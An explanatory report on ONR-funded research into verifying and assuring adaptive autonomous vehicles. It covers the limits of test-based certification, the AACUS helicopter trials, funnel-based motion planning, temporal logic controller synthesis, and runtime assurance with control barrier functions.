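# Research on verification and assured behavior funded by the ONR Science of Autonomy program

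## What is the program, and why are adaptive systems hard to certify?

Science of Autonomy is a research program of the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funds science for the US Navy and Marine Corps. Since 2009 it has supported university work on methods that let aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles act without constant human direction. Part of that work concerns verification, which means showing that a system meets its stated requirements. Verification is routine for an autopilot but much harder for a vehicle that learns, or retunes its own controls, in waters or airspace that nobody modeled beforehand.

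Marc Steinberg has been the program's officer since it began. According to Penn State's seminar notice *Science of Autonomy*, he had already worked in the naval laboratories for 20 years. He spent some of that time on adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts its own settings during operation, and reconfigurable control, in which it reassigns the remaining control surfaces after a failure. Both methods change the behavior that an inspector would like to stay fixed.

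The Office of Naval Research (ONR) funds both basic and early applied research through its Science of Autonomy program, according to the program's current web page. In basic research, ONR wants methods that are mathematically rigorous or rest on general scientific principles. The last of the five challenges it lists there is "verification and safe autonomy" in complex, uncertain naval environments. Early applied research brings these methods closer to naval use. ONR asks how well results from analysis or simple laboratory experiments hold up at the scale of naval operations. It also wants systematic ways to verify, validate and test machine learning, decentralized control and other new methods from basic research. The program does not focus on new vehicles, sensors or radios.

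The page doesn't list awards, so it is hard to tell what the program has paid for. Many papers thank ONR without naming a program. Part of the money also flows through the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), through which the Defense Department funds university teams, typically for five years, on topics set by ONR or its Army or Air Force counterpart. For example, the Department of Defense (2021) award list includes a project called CLEVR-AI under ONR, and University of Michigan's *$7.5M MURI to make dynamic AI smarter and safer* (2021) adds the budget and the lead institution, Northeastern University. Such entries identify the agency but not the program within it. This report therefore uses the label "Science of Autonomy" only for work whose source names the program or its officer, and calls everything else "ONR" work. An officer's name is fair evidence because program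 officers help guide the research they fund. In the Office of Naval Research's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2018 Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program* (2017), the department credits MURI's success to their close management and research guidance.

Readers often confuse this work with Assured Autonomy, a program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), and with *Verifiable, Control-Oriented Learning On The Fly*, a 2018 Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI) project funded by the Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR). In the MURI project, Ufuk Topcu of the University of Texas at Austin leads research on systems that learn during operation and still carry verifiable guarantees.

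### Why the usual evidence runs out

Verification is one part of getting a machine into service. Validation means showing that the requirements and the system suit the intended job. Certification is an authority's formal acceptance, based on evidence from verification and validation, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

The certification process works well for automation, even when the task is dangerous. The Navy has a system that lands jets on aircraft carriers without the pilot touching the controls. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020) describes how testers certify it. They fly 30 to 40 hours following a written test plan. The main criterion is 95% confidence that the average point where the arresting hook meets the deck lies within 15 feet of the target. The Navy repeats the certification every 24 months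 on a carrier, and may require a full one when a new type of aircraft arrives or someone moves the equipment.

That procedure relies on some assumptions that do not hold for an adaptive system. A requirement pairs a condition with a response: at 10,000 feet, in level acceleration, the aircraft shall reach 300 knots. If the software is fixed, a passed test is evidence about every later flight under the same condition. An adaptive controller's response also depends on what it has encountered since the test, so the result describes the controller only as it was when tested.

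The range of operating conditions also makes adaptive systems hard to certify. Testers can list the wind, deck motion and aircraft types for a carrier landing, but not everything a vehicle will meet in months alone at sea. The Office of Naval Research asks for methods that suit missions lasting far longer than the planners' information stays valid, long enough that problems outside the usual failure analyses become likely. Even when testers can list the conditions, there are soon too many combinations to test. Thirty independent yes-or-no conditions give more than a billion. In 2015 a Pentagon working group, which Costello cites, called this "state-space explosion" and put it among the main obstacles to verifying autonomy, along with unpredictable environments and emergent behavior.

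An adaptive system also changes itself, perhaps continually, and each change can invalidate what earlier tests established. When the Navy changes the carrier landing system, by contrast, engineers can say what changed and rerun the relevant tests.

A little arithmetic shows how much this costs. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of running n hours without any failure is then e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance:

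e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

To show a rate below one failure per million hours, testers need about three million hours without a failure. That is some 340 years of continuous operation for one vehicle, or nearly three and a half years for a hundred. If one failure occurs, they need about 4.7 million hours in total.

All of this assumes that neither the system nor the mix of conditions changes. If the software changes after two million hours, those hours count toward the new version only if someone can show that the change did not affect the relevant behavior. A controller that revises itself every hour accumulates at most one hour of operation per version, so the formula gives a bound of three failures per hour, which is too weak to provide any assurance.

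Test hours can count as evidence about the controller and its learning rule taken together, because the rule stays the same while the controller changes. But this requires the system's experience in testing to resemble its experience in service, since that experience determines what the system becomes. Testers cannot promise that resemblance for a vehicle on a long deployment in poorly known waters. Testing alone is therefore not enough, which is the practical case for mathematical proof and for safeguards that act during operation.

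### A cleared aircraft and a trusted pilot

Naval aviation has long relied on a person to handle conditions that no test plan covers. Costello, a naval officer, shows in a University of Maryland dissertation that this arrangement rests on two separate judgments.

At the Naval Air Systems Command, engineers in fields such as flight controls, software and system safety judge the aircraft. Each reviews the evidence for their own area and signs off on it. Together, their approvals result in a flight clearance, which means that the aircraft can do its mission safely with a qualified pilot.

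A commanding officer decides whether a pilot is qualified to command a naval helicopter. The candidate needs at least 500 flight hours, including 150 in rotary-wing aircraft, and must pass a syllabus and an oral board that typically lasts two hours. Senior board members ask about situations with no clear answer. One commander asks about a one-way mission with no guarantee of a safe recovery. The final decision depends on whether the commanding officer trusts the candidate's judgment when things go wrong, and Costello calls this qualification process a trust process.

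An aircraft without a pilot no longer meets the main condition of the engineers' clearance. The Navy's unmanned aircraft have so far avoided this problem by either keeping a human operator responsible or following a script. The X-47, which landed on a carrier in July 2013, was largely scripted. If it lost contact with its controllers, it would fly a preplanned approach to one of three airports or ditch in the sea. The Naval Research Advisory Committee's *How Autonomy Can Transform Naval Operations* (2012) named trust as one of two keys to putting autonomy into service, and recommended new protocols and better facilities for testing it.

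Costello proposes certifying what the machine will not do. His example is a helicopter landing at an unprepared site, where pilots run through a checklist of size, slope, wind, elevation, escape route and power. He turns the list into eight pass-or-fail assessments and permits a landing only when all eight pass, which is one of 256 possible combinations of results. Within those limits the software may choose any landing spot, such as anywhere on the clear middle of a football field. At the edge of the limits it reverts to fixed, predictable behavior.

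He wrote the rules into a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and applied them to 11 hypothetical sites. The rules accepted the one sound site and rejected the ten with a defect. Four naval commanders with authority to qualify helicopter pilots agreed that the rules were adequate, provided the assumptions behind them held. That condition is important because a proof about the rules takes "no obstruction" as an input. It does not show whether the sensors and software can tell an obstruction from something harmless, such as a tumbleweed.

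### The AACUS flight tests

Costello had relevant flight data from the Autonomous Aerial Cargo Utility System (AACUS), a kit of sensors and computers for flying supply helicopters to Marines in the field. The contractor Aurora Flight Sciences installed it on a UH-1 helicopter with decision software called TALOS, which used laser scans of the ground to choose where to land. A test pilot sat at the controls throughout because the Federal Aviation Administration required it.

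Costello credits an ONR contract but does not name a program within ONR. Science of Autonomy is unlikely to have funded the work because it focuses on methods rather than vehicles. The funding can safely be attributed only to ONR.

The 21 flights he analyzed took place between December 2017 and May 2018, and he later sorted them into the two stages of military testing. Developmental testing compares a system with its contract, while operational testing checks whether it can do the mission under realistic conditions. The stages correspond closely to verification and validation.

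| | Developmental stage | Operational stage |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Quantico, Virginia | Twentynine Palms, California |
| Flights | 6 | 15 |
| Who chose the landing zones | Test team | Marines on exercise |
| Standard | Contract requirements | Judgment of the safety pilot |
| Autonomous landings | 33 | 46 in the text; the flight table adds up to 47 |
| Landings aborted for safety | 0 | 0 |
| Flights with a failed criterion | 0 | 2 |
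| Costello's verdict | Pass | Neither effective nor suitable |

At Quantico, the software had to find a clear circle with a 10-meter radius, with another 10 meters between its edge and any obstacle, on a slope of less than about three degrees. It also had to detect an 18-inch equipment case on the ground and break off an approach when something entered the landing zone, which the team tested by driving a golf cart into it. TALOS passed every test the team ran, but the pilot still overrode it at times. TALOS stopped searching as soon as it found a spot that met the rules, and on the first flight it chose one spot too close to a road and another too close to people.

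The number of landings is weak evidence by itself. Costello set the pass mark at 25 landings without a safety abort, and describes the figure as nominal. At the 95% confidence level used in the 3/n rule, 25 clean landings are compatible with a failure rate as high as 11% per landing, and the 33 actual landings with a rate of almost 9%. Those bounds also assume that the landings are a fair sample of service conditions, and choreographed flights are not.

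In the California desert, vegetation made it difficult for TALOS to find landing sites. On the first flight there, TALOS examined four sites and accepted two. The pilot thought the helicopter could have landed at the other two, with care and help from the crew. On a later flight, Marines had marked the landing point with sandbags, which is standard practice. TALOS classified the sandbags as obstructions and picked another spot, so the pilot took over and landed on the dirt runway where the Marines wanted the aircraft. Late in the exercise, a group of Marines needed water, but TALOS could not find an acceptable landing site among the bushes, so the pilot landed manually.

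Other results were good. The laser worked in blowing dust, and TALOS completed a landing in what the pilot considered a full brownout, when dust raised by the rotor wash hides the ground.

Senior officers who qualify helicopter commanders reviewed the results and unanimously agreed that the system fell short of their standard. Costello concludes that the Navy would not have granted a clearance. That verdict calls for caution because AACUS was a technology demonstration whose generous safety margins caused many of its refusals, and because the same pilot flew every flight. Costello also judges that none of the disputed landing decisions in California would have been unsafe. The tests still show that a system can meet its contract and be unfit for the job, in this case because the contract did not mention sandbags. TALOS ran on programmed rules, so the problem arose without any learning.

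Two more serious events are missing from the table because they happened outside the landing phase. On December 12, 2017, the helicopter left a simulated base and flew toward trees whose height the software had misjudged. On January 23, 2018, the planned route after takeoff ran through trees. The pilot took control both times, and Costello writes that the January flight would otherwise have ended in a mishap. The laser had worked, but its readings took seconds to reach the internal height map the software used to plan its route, and when the helicopter turned toward its departure heading, the trees came into view too late. The team added a pause at takeoff, and the problem did not recur.

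The repair is a small example of how evidence can go out of date when a system changes. Costello could pool flights from before and after it because, by his account, later changes to the software did not affect how it chose a landing site. Engineers had written those changes and knew what each one affected. When a system's own learning alters thousands of parameters at once, nobody can show by inspection that the changes leave a given behavior unaffected.

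### Systems that misjudge their own competence

The tree incidents also fit a problem that ONR had put to universities a few months earlier, in a 2018 MURI competition topic called "Self-Assessment of Proficiency for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems". ONR wrote that autonomous systems cannot recognize how well they are doing, or could do, at a task, and called this a significant shortcoming. Steinberg, the program's officer, was one of three contacts for the topic.

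Researchers had done a good deal of work on machines that diagnose known faults, but ONR complained that it did not cover cases in which nothing is broken and the system is simply operating beyond its experience and training data. A fault detector on the AACUS helicopter, for example, might well have reported that the laser was healthy as the aircraft headed into the trees. ONR wanted estimates of proficiency before, during and after a task. It also warned that a self-assessment restricted to the learning system's own inputs could inherit that system's brittleness. Methods for improving performance by adaptation were out of scope because the aim was for the machine to detect its limits, whether or not it could extend them.

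Steinberg is also named on MURI topics outside verification. The Office of Naval Research's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2022 Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program* (2021) lists Steinberg on topics about self-powered soft materials and about teams of humans and autonomous systems. Safety returned as a separate topic in the Office of Naval Research's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2025 Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program* (2024), where ONR's topics include "Safety of Intelligent Autonomous Systems under Dynamic Conditions".

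## Can a controller be built so that it is correct from the start?

In 2010, long before the self-assessment topic, ONR asked for drones that engineers could prove safe in advance. The MURI topic was "Provably-Safe Perception-Based Control for Autonomous UAS Operations around Complex Unstructured Terrain" (UAS stands for unmanned aircraft system). ONR funded a team led by Russ Tedrake of MIT, with Harvard, Carnegie Mellon, New York University and Stanford. A linked team came from the University of Washington, Boston University, the University of Maryland and the University of North Carolina.

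*ONR-Funded Research Studying Birds’ Flight Will Inform UAS Design* (Rees, 2012) reprints ONR's announcement of a five-year project to develop a small aircraft that could avoid obstacles in cluttered surroundings at up to 5 meters per second, preferably with cheap, light cameras as its main sensors. Tedrake's team flew birds and a drone through an artificial forest of tall pipes at a Harvard field station and hoped to move to a real forest by the end of the project. A linked team studied birds, bats and hawk moths in the wild. The announcement names Steinberg as an officer of the Science of Autonomy program, so the project fits under that program.

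Calin Belta, a control theorist then at Boston University, contributed the proof part of the linked team's plan. In Morgansen's draft proposal to Steinberg, *Integrated sensing, dynamics and control for bio-inspired agile flight*, Belta offers to reduce an aircraft's continuous motion to a finite model and compute a safe control strategy from it. In this approach, called correct-by-construction synthesis, a program uses a formal specification to compute a controller that satisfies it on the given model. Tedrake's group worked at a lower level, on proofs about single maneuvers.

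### Funnels around a planned path

A drone never follows its planned path exactly, because gusts push it off and the controller has to steer it back. Majumdar and Tedrake (2016), in *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning*, compute a region around each path, called a funnel, that the aircraft cannot leave as long as the disturbances stay within stated limits. The funnel is an outer estimate of the reachable set, which is all the states the aircraft can get to from its possible starting states.

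Let x be the aircraft's deviation from the plan in position, attitude and the corresponding velocities. The funnel at time t consists of all deviations for which V(t, x) ≤ ρ(t). V is a Lyapunov function, here a measure of deviation that is never negative, and ρ is a bound that may change along the path. An aircraft that starts inside the funnel stays there if, for every allowed disturbance,

V(t, x) = ρ(t) implies dV/dt < dρ/dt

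The aircraft can escape only by crossing the wall, where V equals ρ. But V grows more slowly than ρ there, so the aircraft moves back inside.

A one-dimensional case shows what the proof involves. Suppose a drone is x meters to one side of its line and the controller steers it back at x meters per second. Wind pushes it sideways at w meters per second, with w between −0.5 and 0.5, so dx/dt = −x + w. Take V = x² and a constant bound of 0.36, which gives a funnel reaching 0.6 meters to each side. Since the bound is constant, V has to fall everywhere on the wall. Its rate of fall is

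−dV/dt = 2x² − 2xw = (x − w)² + (x² − 0.36) + (0.25 − w²) + 0.11

The square (x − w)² is never negative, 0.25 − w² is never negative for the allowed winds, and x² − 0.36 is zero on the wall. V therefore falls at the wall at a rate of at least 0.11 for any allowed wind. If the wind can reach 0.7 meters per second, V can rise at the wall and the guarantee no longer holds.

This one line of algebra covers infinitely many combinations of position and wind, which no number of test flights could do. For a real aircraft, a computer searches for a similar identity with many more variables. Checking whether a polynomial ever goes negative is intractable in general. It is much easier to check whether the polynomial is a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. Majumdar and Tedrake therefore approximate the aircraft's dynamics with polynomials and use an optimization method called sums-of-squares programming.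 The search alternates between finding the factors that complete the identity and adjusting V and ρ to shrink the funnel, because a loose funnel would rule out gaps that the aircraft could safely fly through.

The program can adjust the controller in the same search. For a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, computing each funnel took 20 to 25 minutes on a desktop computer. That is far too slow for use in flight, so the drone has to carry a library of precomputed funnels.

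### Choosing and chaining funnels in flight

An aircraft responds to its controls the same way whatever its position and heading, so the planner can move a stored funnel to the aircraft's current position. One funnel can follow another if every state in which the aircraft might leave the first lies in the inlet of the second after such a shift. Because the shift accounts for position, the offline check only has to compare quantities such as speed, bank angle and rate of turn.

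In flight, the planner checks the compatible funnels in order of preference. It takes the first one it can shift so that the inlet contains the aircraft's current state and the funnel touches no reported obstacle. If it finds none, it orders a failsafe maneuver such as hovering, which engineers must have verified from every state in which the planner might need it. The planner chooses again when a maneuver ends, a newly detected obstacle blocks the funnel, or the aircraft leaves the funnel. The proof rules out leaving the funnel unless a gust exceeds the assumed limit.

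A planner that uses funnels can choose a different path from one that stays as far as possible from obstacles. In one simulation, a vehicle had two closely spaced obstacles ahead. The path around them kept a greater distance but required a sharp turn that was sensitive to errors in speed. The funnel for the straight path fitted between the obstacles, so the planner went through the gap. Over 100 randomly generated courses, the funnel planner usually got farther before a collision than a planner that maximized distance from obstacles.

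### Trials with a small airplane

Majumdar and Tedrake then tested the method on a 76.6-gram model airplane with a 44-centimeter wingspan. It flew at about 12 miles per hour (5.4 meters per second), slightly above the MURI's target speed. A motion-capture system in the room measured the positions of the airplane and the obstacles, and a separate computer did the planning.

The researchers first launched the airplane 30 times into a single funnel from varying initial states, and it stayed inside every time. By the 3/n rule, that result is still consistent with an escape rate of about 10% per flight. They then computed a library of 40 maneuvers and set up 15 obstacle courses with poles and, in one case, a hoop with 23 centimeters of clearance beyond each wingtip. About 35% of the gaps between obstacles were narrower than the wingspan. The planner received the obstacle positions only after launch.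 The airplane cleared 14 of the 15 courses, and five more flights through one of them also succeeded. The researchers repeated a few runs in which a bad launch had triggered the failsafe.

On the failed course, the airplane clipped a pole near the end of its flight. The planner had picked an aggressive maneuver that drove the control surfaces to their limits. Majumdar and Tedrake had computed the funnels assuming that this would not happen. They had a way to include the limits but left it out to save computing time.

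The trials covered less than the theory in other ways too. The room had space for only one funnel per flight, so the experiments did not test chaining. For the 30-flight test, the researchers tuned the controller first and computed its funnel afterward, with no allowance for gusts or modeling errors. They also checked the wall condition at only ten instants along the path and acknowledge that such sampling does not give an exact certificate. The flights are good evidence that the model was accurate in still indoor air, but they provide little evidence about whether a funnel designed for wind would hold in wind. Majumdar and Tedrake credit an ONR MURI grant and do not name Science of Autonomy.

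### A speed limit for any planner

A library helps only if at least one of its funnels fits between the trees. For the simulated quadrotor, Majumdar and Tedrake found limits on the size and spacing of obstacles that guarantee a suitable funnel always exists, so the quadrotor could fly indefinitely. Karaman and Frazzoli (2012), in *High-speed Flight in an Ergodic Forest*, ask when indefinite flight is possible in a random forest, considering every possible planner.

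In the model, trees are disks scattered over an infinite plane, and the flyer, called a bird, is a point moving among them. The forest is ergodic, which roughly means that its statistics are the same everywhere and that trees far apart are almost independent of each other. The bird's dynamics are the same at every location, and a slower bird can follow any path that a faster one can. The planner knows the position and size of every tree in advance.

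Under these assumptions, there is a critical speed below which an endless collision-free path through the forest exists with probability one, and above which, with probability one, there is no such path. Depending on the forest and the bird, the critical speed may be zero or infinite.

The proof has two steps. First, shifting the whole forest sideways cannot create or destroy an endless path, and in an ergodic forest any event unaffected by such shifts has probability zero or one. Second, slowing down can only add paths, so as the speed rises the probability of an endless path can drop from one to zero only once. The first step needs the ergodic assumption, because if a coin toss decides whether the entire forest is sparse or dense, an endless path may exist with probability one half.

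Karaman and Frazzoli also bound the critical speed for a simple model of a bird that flies forward at a constant speed and can dodge sideways up to a maximum speed. The trees all have the same radius and stand completely at random. With one tree of 1-meter radius per 100 square meters, their formulas put the critical speed between about 14 and 440 times the bird's maximum sideways speed. That range is too wide to set a speed limit for an actual drone, although their simulations narrow it. Above the upper bound, the bird's chance of surviving shrinks exponentially with flight time.

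MIT News' *Speed limit for birds* reports that a bird above the critical speed is sure to crash, however much it knows about the forest, which agrees with the theorem. Below the limit, according to the article, a bird has "a fair chance" of flying without a collision, whereas Karaman and Frazzoli prove that a safe path exists with probability one. The article's wording makes some sense for a bird that starts at an arbitrary spot, since a tree may already be too close to avoid. It is too optimistic for a drone that sees only nearby trees, because, as Karaman and Frazzoli point out, a path may exist that no planner with limited sight can find. The result is therefore useful mainly for showing that above a certain speed, better sensors and software cannot prevent a crash.

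The paper does not name a funder. In its announcement, ONR presents a theoretical threshold speed as one of the MURI's discoveries and says that the probability of an accident "lowers dramatically" below that speed.

### From a mission to a strategy

Avoiding trees is only part of a mission. A drone may also have to visit places in a certain order or keep returning to them. Engineers can write such requirements in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. "Visit A and B again and again, never enter C" becomes

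always eventually A, and always eventually B, and always not C

The next step is to build a finite abstraction, which divides the drone's surroundings into cells and records which moves between cells its controllers can guarantee. Suppose there are six cells, the drone starts in cell 1, and it can move only up, down, left or right.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | A | C | B |
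| Bottom | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A program then translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks progress. Here it has three states, "A next", "B next" and "failed". It starts in "A next", switches to "B next" when the drone reaches A, and switches back when the drone reaches B. If the drone enters C, the automaton goes to "failed" and stays there. The drone fulfills the mission if the automaton switches between the first two states forever.

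Finally, the program combines the map with the automaton. Each node of the combined graph is a pair such as "cell 2, wants B". With C removed, the drone can encounter eight pairs, and an ordinary graph search finds a loop through all of them:

A → 1 → 2 → 3 → B → 3 → 2 → 1 → A

The strategy specifies a move for each pair of cell and target. In cell 2, for example, the drone goes right if its next target is B and left if it is A. A rule based on the cell alone would fail, because the drone would always leave cell 2 in the same direction. The search always ends because the graph is finite. If it finds no suitable loop, no strategy can fulfill the mission on that map.

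Now suppose there is wind, and each time the drone leaves cell 2, there is a 5% chance that a gust carries it up into C. Every round trip crosses cell 2 twice, so the chance of completing ten round trips is about 36%, and the chance of continuing forever is zero. Engineers describe such a system as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to the possible next states with known probabilities. *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2011), from Belta's group, gives a method for finding a policy that satisfies the formula with probability one, if one exists. The group aimed to find an optimal policy among those that do, and believed nobody had attempted this before for this kind of model. In the windy example, no policy satisfies the formula with probability one, so the designers would have to change the route or the requirement.

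Another difficulty arises when a drone plans only a few moves ahead and then replans, as engineers often prefer when conditions change. The drone might go back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever, never entering C but never reaching B either. Each short plan would look safe, yet the mission would fail. A planner can prevent this by accepting only plans that bring the drone closer to its next required visit. *Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Control for Finite Deterministic Systems* (2012), also from Belta's group, addresses how to combine such short-range planning with a provably correct strategy.

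Both papers credit a 2009 ONR MURI grant, which is separate from the grant that funded the work on funnels. Neither paper mentions Science of Autonomy when crediting the MURI grant. The 2011 paper also credits the Army, the Air Force and the National Science Foundation.

The main practical limit of this approach is the size of the map. An airplane model with 12 state variables, each divided into ten intervals, would have a trillion cells. Majumdar and Tedrake avoid such a grid by working with polynomials, and they note that grid-based methods for computing reachable sets have been hard to scale beyond five or six dimensions. Synthesis from temporal logic therefore works best for high-level decisions on a coarse map. Other controllers carry out the moves between cells, and the safety of the mission depends on the guarantee for each move.

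### Does the proof cover the aircraft?

The main objection to all of this work is that a proof covers a model, and the aircraft may not behave like its model. For example, the airplane would have clipped the pole even if the algebra were flawless, because the assumption about the control surfaces was false.

Majumdar and Tedrake's answer is partly to build the uncertainty into the model. A designer can allow for stronger gusts or less certain speeds, but this makes the funnels wider and leaves fewer usable gaps. They also used the 30 flights to test whether their model was good enough. When the aircraft clipped the pole, they could identify which assumption had failed and knew how to correct the computation, because their assumptions were explicit. An engineer who tunes a controller by trial and error may have no explicit assumptions to check. Still, someone has to choose the limits on the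 disturbances, and Majumdar and Tedrake concede that strict limits may be wrong in practice or make the aircraft too cautious. They suggest calculating probabilities of leaving the funnel instead.

Majumdar and Tedrake solve less of the perception problem, even though perception was in the title of the MURI topic. Their planner assumes that the sensors report regions guaranteed to contain every nearby obstacle. If a camera misses a branch, the planner may choose a funnel that runs through it. The same would have happened with the AACUS helicopter, whose map did not yet show the trees ahead. Majumdar and Tedrake acknowledge that sensors do miss obstacles, that only probabilistic guarantees are then possible, and that the problem remains open.

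Outdoor flights by Tedrake's group suggest how much this matters. In *High-Speed Autonomous Obstacle Avoidance with Pushbroom Stereo*, Barry, Florence and Tedrake describe a 664-gram airplane that avoided trees at 10 to 14 meters per second, with all its cameras and computers on board. That is at least twice the MURI's target speed, although the flights' connection to the MURI is uncertain. The airplane chose from a library of ordinary trajectories, usually only seven, without funnels or proofs. It succeeded in 16 of 26 flights near obstacles, including all eight near artificial poles or a pair of trees but only eight of the 18 among many trees.

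Barry and colleagues attribute five of the ten failures to vision and five to control. In two of the control failures, the airplane was already banked when it began a maneuver designed to start from level flight. In one of these, the airplane was banked left when the system selected a left turn. The controller first rolled it right to match the start of the stored trajectory, and it hit the obstacle. A funnel planner would have rejected that maneuver if the airplane's state lay outside the funnel's inlet, although with so few maneuvers it might have found no alternative. Funnels would not have prevented the vision failures, whose causes included poor camera calibration and an obstacle that the system did not detect.

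Researchers at Carnegie Mellon, which belonged to the MIT-led team, tried to turn camera images directly into steering commands. In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (2012), Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues trained a controller on flights by human pilots and used it to steer a small quadrotor around trees in real forests. *Learning Transferable Policies for Monocular Reactive MAV Control* (2016) reports later forest flights with a single camera at up to 1.5 meters per second, less than a third of the MURI's target speed. A funnel planner's proof cannot simply be carried over to such a controller, because the planner needs a separate list of obstacles and the controller does not use one.

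Belta, now at the University of Maryland, has since moved toward learned controllers as well. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025) combines temporal logic with learning and with barrier functions, which are conditions for keeping a system out of unsafe states.

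## Can an unverified controller be kept safe while it runs?

A controller trained on camera images, like the one Carnegie Mellon researchers flew through forests, is hard to prove safe. Engineers can leave it unproven and add a simpler, verified monitor that overrides it when safety is at stake, which is called runtime assurance.

F-16 fighters already carry a system that can take over from an unverified controller, in this case the human pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a training flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

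When software does the flying, the parts are the same. The main controller proposes a command, and the monitor predicts where that command would take the vehicle. A switching rule then passes on either the proposed command or one from a verified backup controller. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule for the Simplex architecture, a standard version of this design:

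u_act = u_des if φ(x) lies in C; otherwise u_act = u_b

Here x is the current state, u_des is the main controller's command, and φ(x) is the state that command would produce one time step later. C is the set of safe states, u_b is the backup's command, and u_act is the command the vehicle carries out.

The guarantee does not depend on how the main controller works, so engineers only have to verify the monitor, the backup and the rule that connects them. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this verification gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers do not have to repeat it when the main controller changes. For a naval flight clearance, engineers could in principle approve the safeguard once and let the learning software keep changing.

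Hobbs and colleagues think some confidence in the main controller is still necessary. If the controller keeps proposing dangerous commands, the backup will keep interrupting it, and the vehicle may stay safe without doing anything useful.

### When must the backup take over?

Engineers still have to prove that the switch comes early enough and that the backup works from that point. A vehicle can be obeying every safety rule and still be certain to break one a moment later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but cannot brake in time. The safe set therefore contains only states from which the backup can keep the vehicle within the safety rules indefinitely.

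Suppose a vehicle approaches a wall at 10 meters per second and its backup controller brakes at 5 meters per second squared. It needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 meters to stop. If the monitor checks every 0.2 seconds, the vehicle covers 2 meters between checks, so the monitor has to switch to the backup as soon as it finds less than 12 meters left. If a wet road limits braking to 4 meters per second squared, the vehicle needs 12.5 meters to stop and hits the wall, even though the monitor worked as designed.

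For an aircraft with many state variables, the safe set may be too complicated to compute in advance. The monitor can instead simulate the backup maneuver in flight, starting from the predicted state, and allow the command only if the maneuver would succeed. Hobbs and colleagues note that computers have only recently become fast enough to do this for realistic systems.

### A filter that intervenes gradually

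A simple switch hands all control to the backup, even if a slight correction would be enough. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. It is a function h(x) of the system's state that is zero or positive when the system is safe. The filter allows only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The safety margin h may shrink, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. Among the commands that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the main controller's command. As *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains, the condition is linear in the command for a broad class of robots. That makes the search a small optimization problem, which a computer can solve many times per second.

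Take a robot 0.5 meters from a wall whose main controller commands 2 meters per second toward it. Let h be the distance to the wall, so that dh/dt is minus the speed. With α equal to 1 per second, the condition becomes

speed ≤ 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 meters per second

The filter therefore cuts the speed from 2 to 0.5 meters per second. The limit then falls with the distance to the wall, which is 0.5e^(−t) meters after t seconds. The robot is about 18 centimeters from the wall after one second and 2.5 centimeters after three, but never touches it. If the main controller commands a turn away from the wall, the filter leaves the command unchanged.

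If α were 4, the limit at half a meter would be 2 meters per second, and the filter would not yet intervene. The robot would then have to brake at 8 meters per second squared instead of 0.5. The example assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. For a heavier machine, h has to include the braking distance, and someone must prove that the machine always has an allowed command that meets the condition.

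### Robot teams and the Robotarium

Magnus Egerstedt's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology applied these filters to teams of robots. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, define h for every pair of robots from their distance, their closing speed and how hard each can brake. If d is the distance, D the minimum separation, and a₁ and a₂ the greatest decelerations, a pair is safe when

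closing speed ≤ √(2(a₁ + a₂)(d − D))

The experiment used three small Khepera robots, which can brake at 2 meters per second squared, and one larger Magellan robot, which can brake at only 0.5. When a Khepera and the Magellan are 0.2 meters farther apart than the minimum separation, they may approach each other at up to 1 meter per second.

Each robot can compute its own part of the correction. If a robot does not know how hard a neighbor can brake, it can start with a low estimate and raise it after watching the neighbor move. Wang and colleagues prove that the pair stays safe during this learning as long as no estimate exceeds the neighbor's true braking ability.

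In the experiment, the four robots had to swap places across a rectangle, using a controller that ignored collisions. The Kheperas turned aside while the Magellan kept going, and all four reached their goals. One run shows that the method can work, but gives little evidence of how often it fails. Wang and Egerstedt credit an ONR grant but do not name a program.

The group put the same kind of filter into daily use in the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech where outsiders run their own code on real robots over the internet. Its papers credit the National Science Foundation, so it is a related case rather than an ONR result. *The Robotarium* (Pickem, Glotfelter and colleagues, 2016) describes an arena of 130 by 90 centimeters with up to 20 robots weighing 60 grams each. Staff screen applicants for access, but the design assumes that users may be careless or malicious.

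The server first simulates submitted code 50 times with random errors in the robots' motion and starting positions. Code may run without the filter only if it causes little enough damage in simulation. Two of the first outside teams, from Texas and Illinois, had treated robots as points and included no collision avoidance, so they depended on the filter.

*Robust Barrier Functions for a Fully Autonomous, Remotely Accessible Swarm-Robotics Testbed* (Emam, Glotfelter and Egerstedt, 2019) reports that hundreds of people had run thousands of experiments on the testbed by 2019. Robots had collided despite the proof that they would not. Wheels slipped and wireless messages got lost, and the original model accounted for neither. After a collision, a human operator had to mark the experiment for a rerun.

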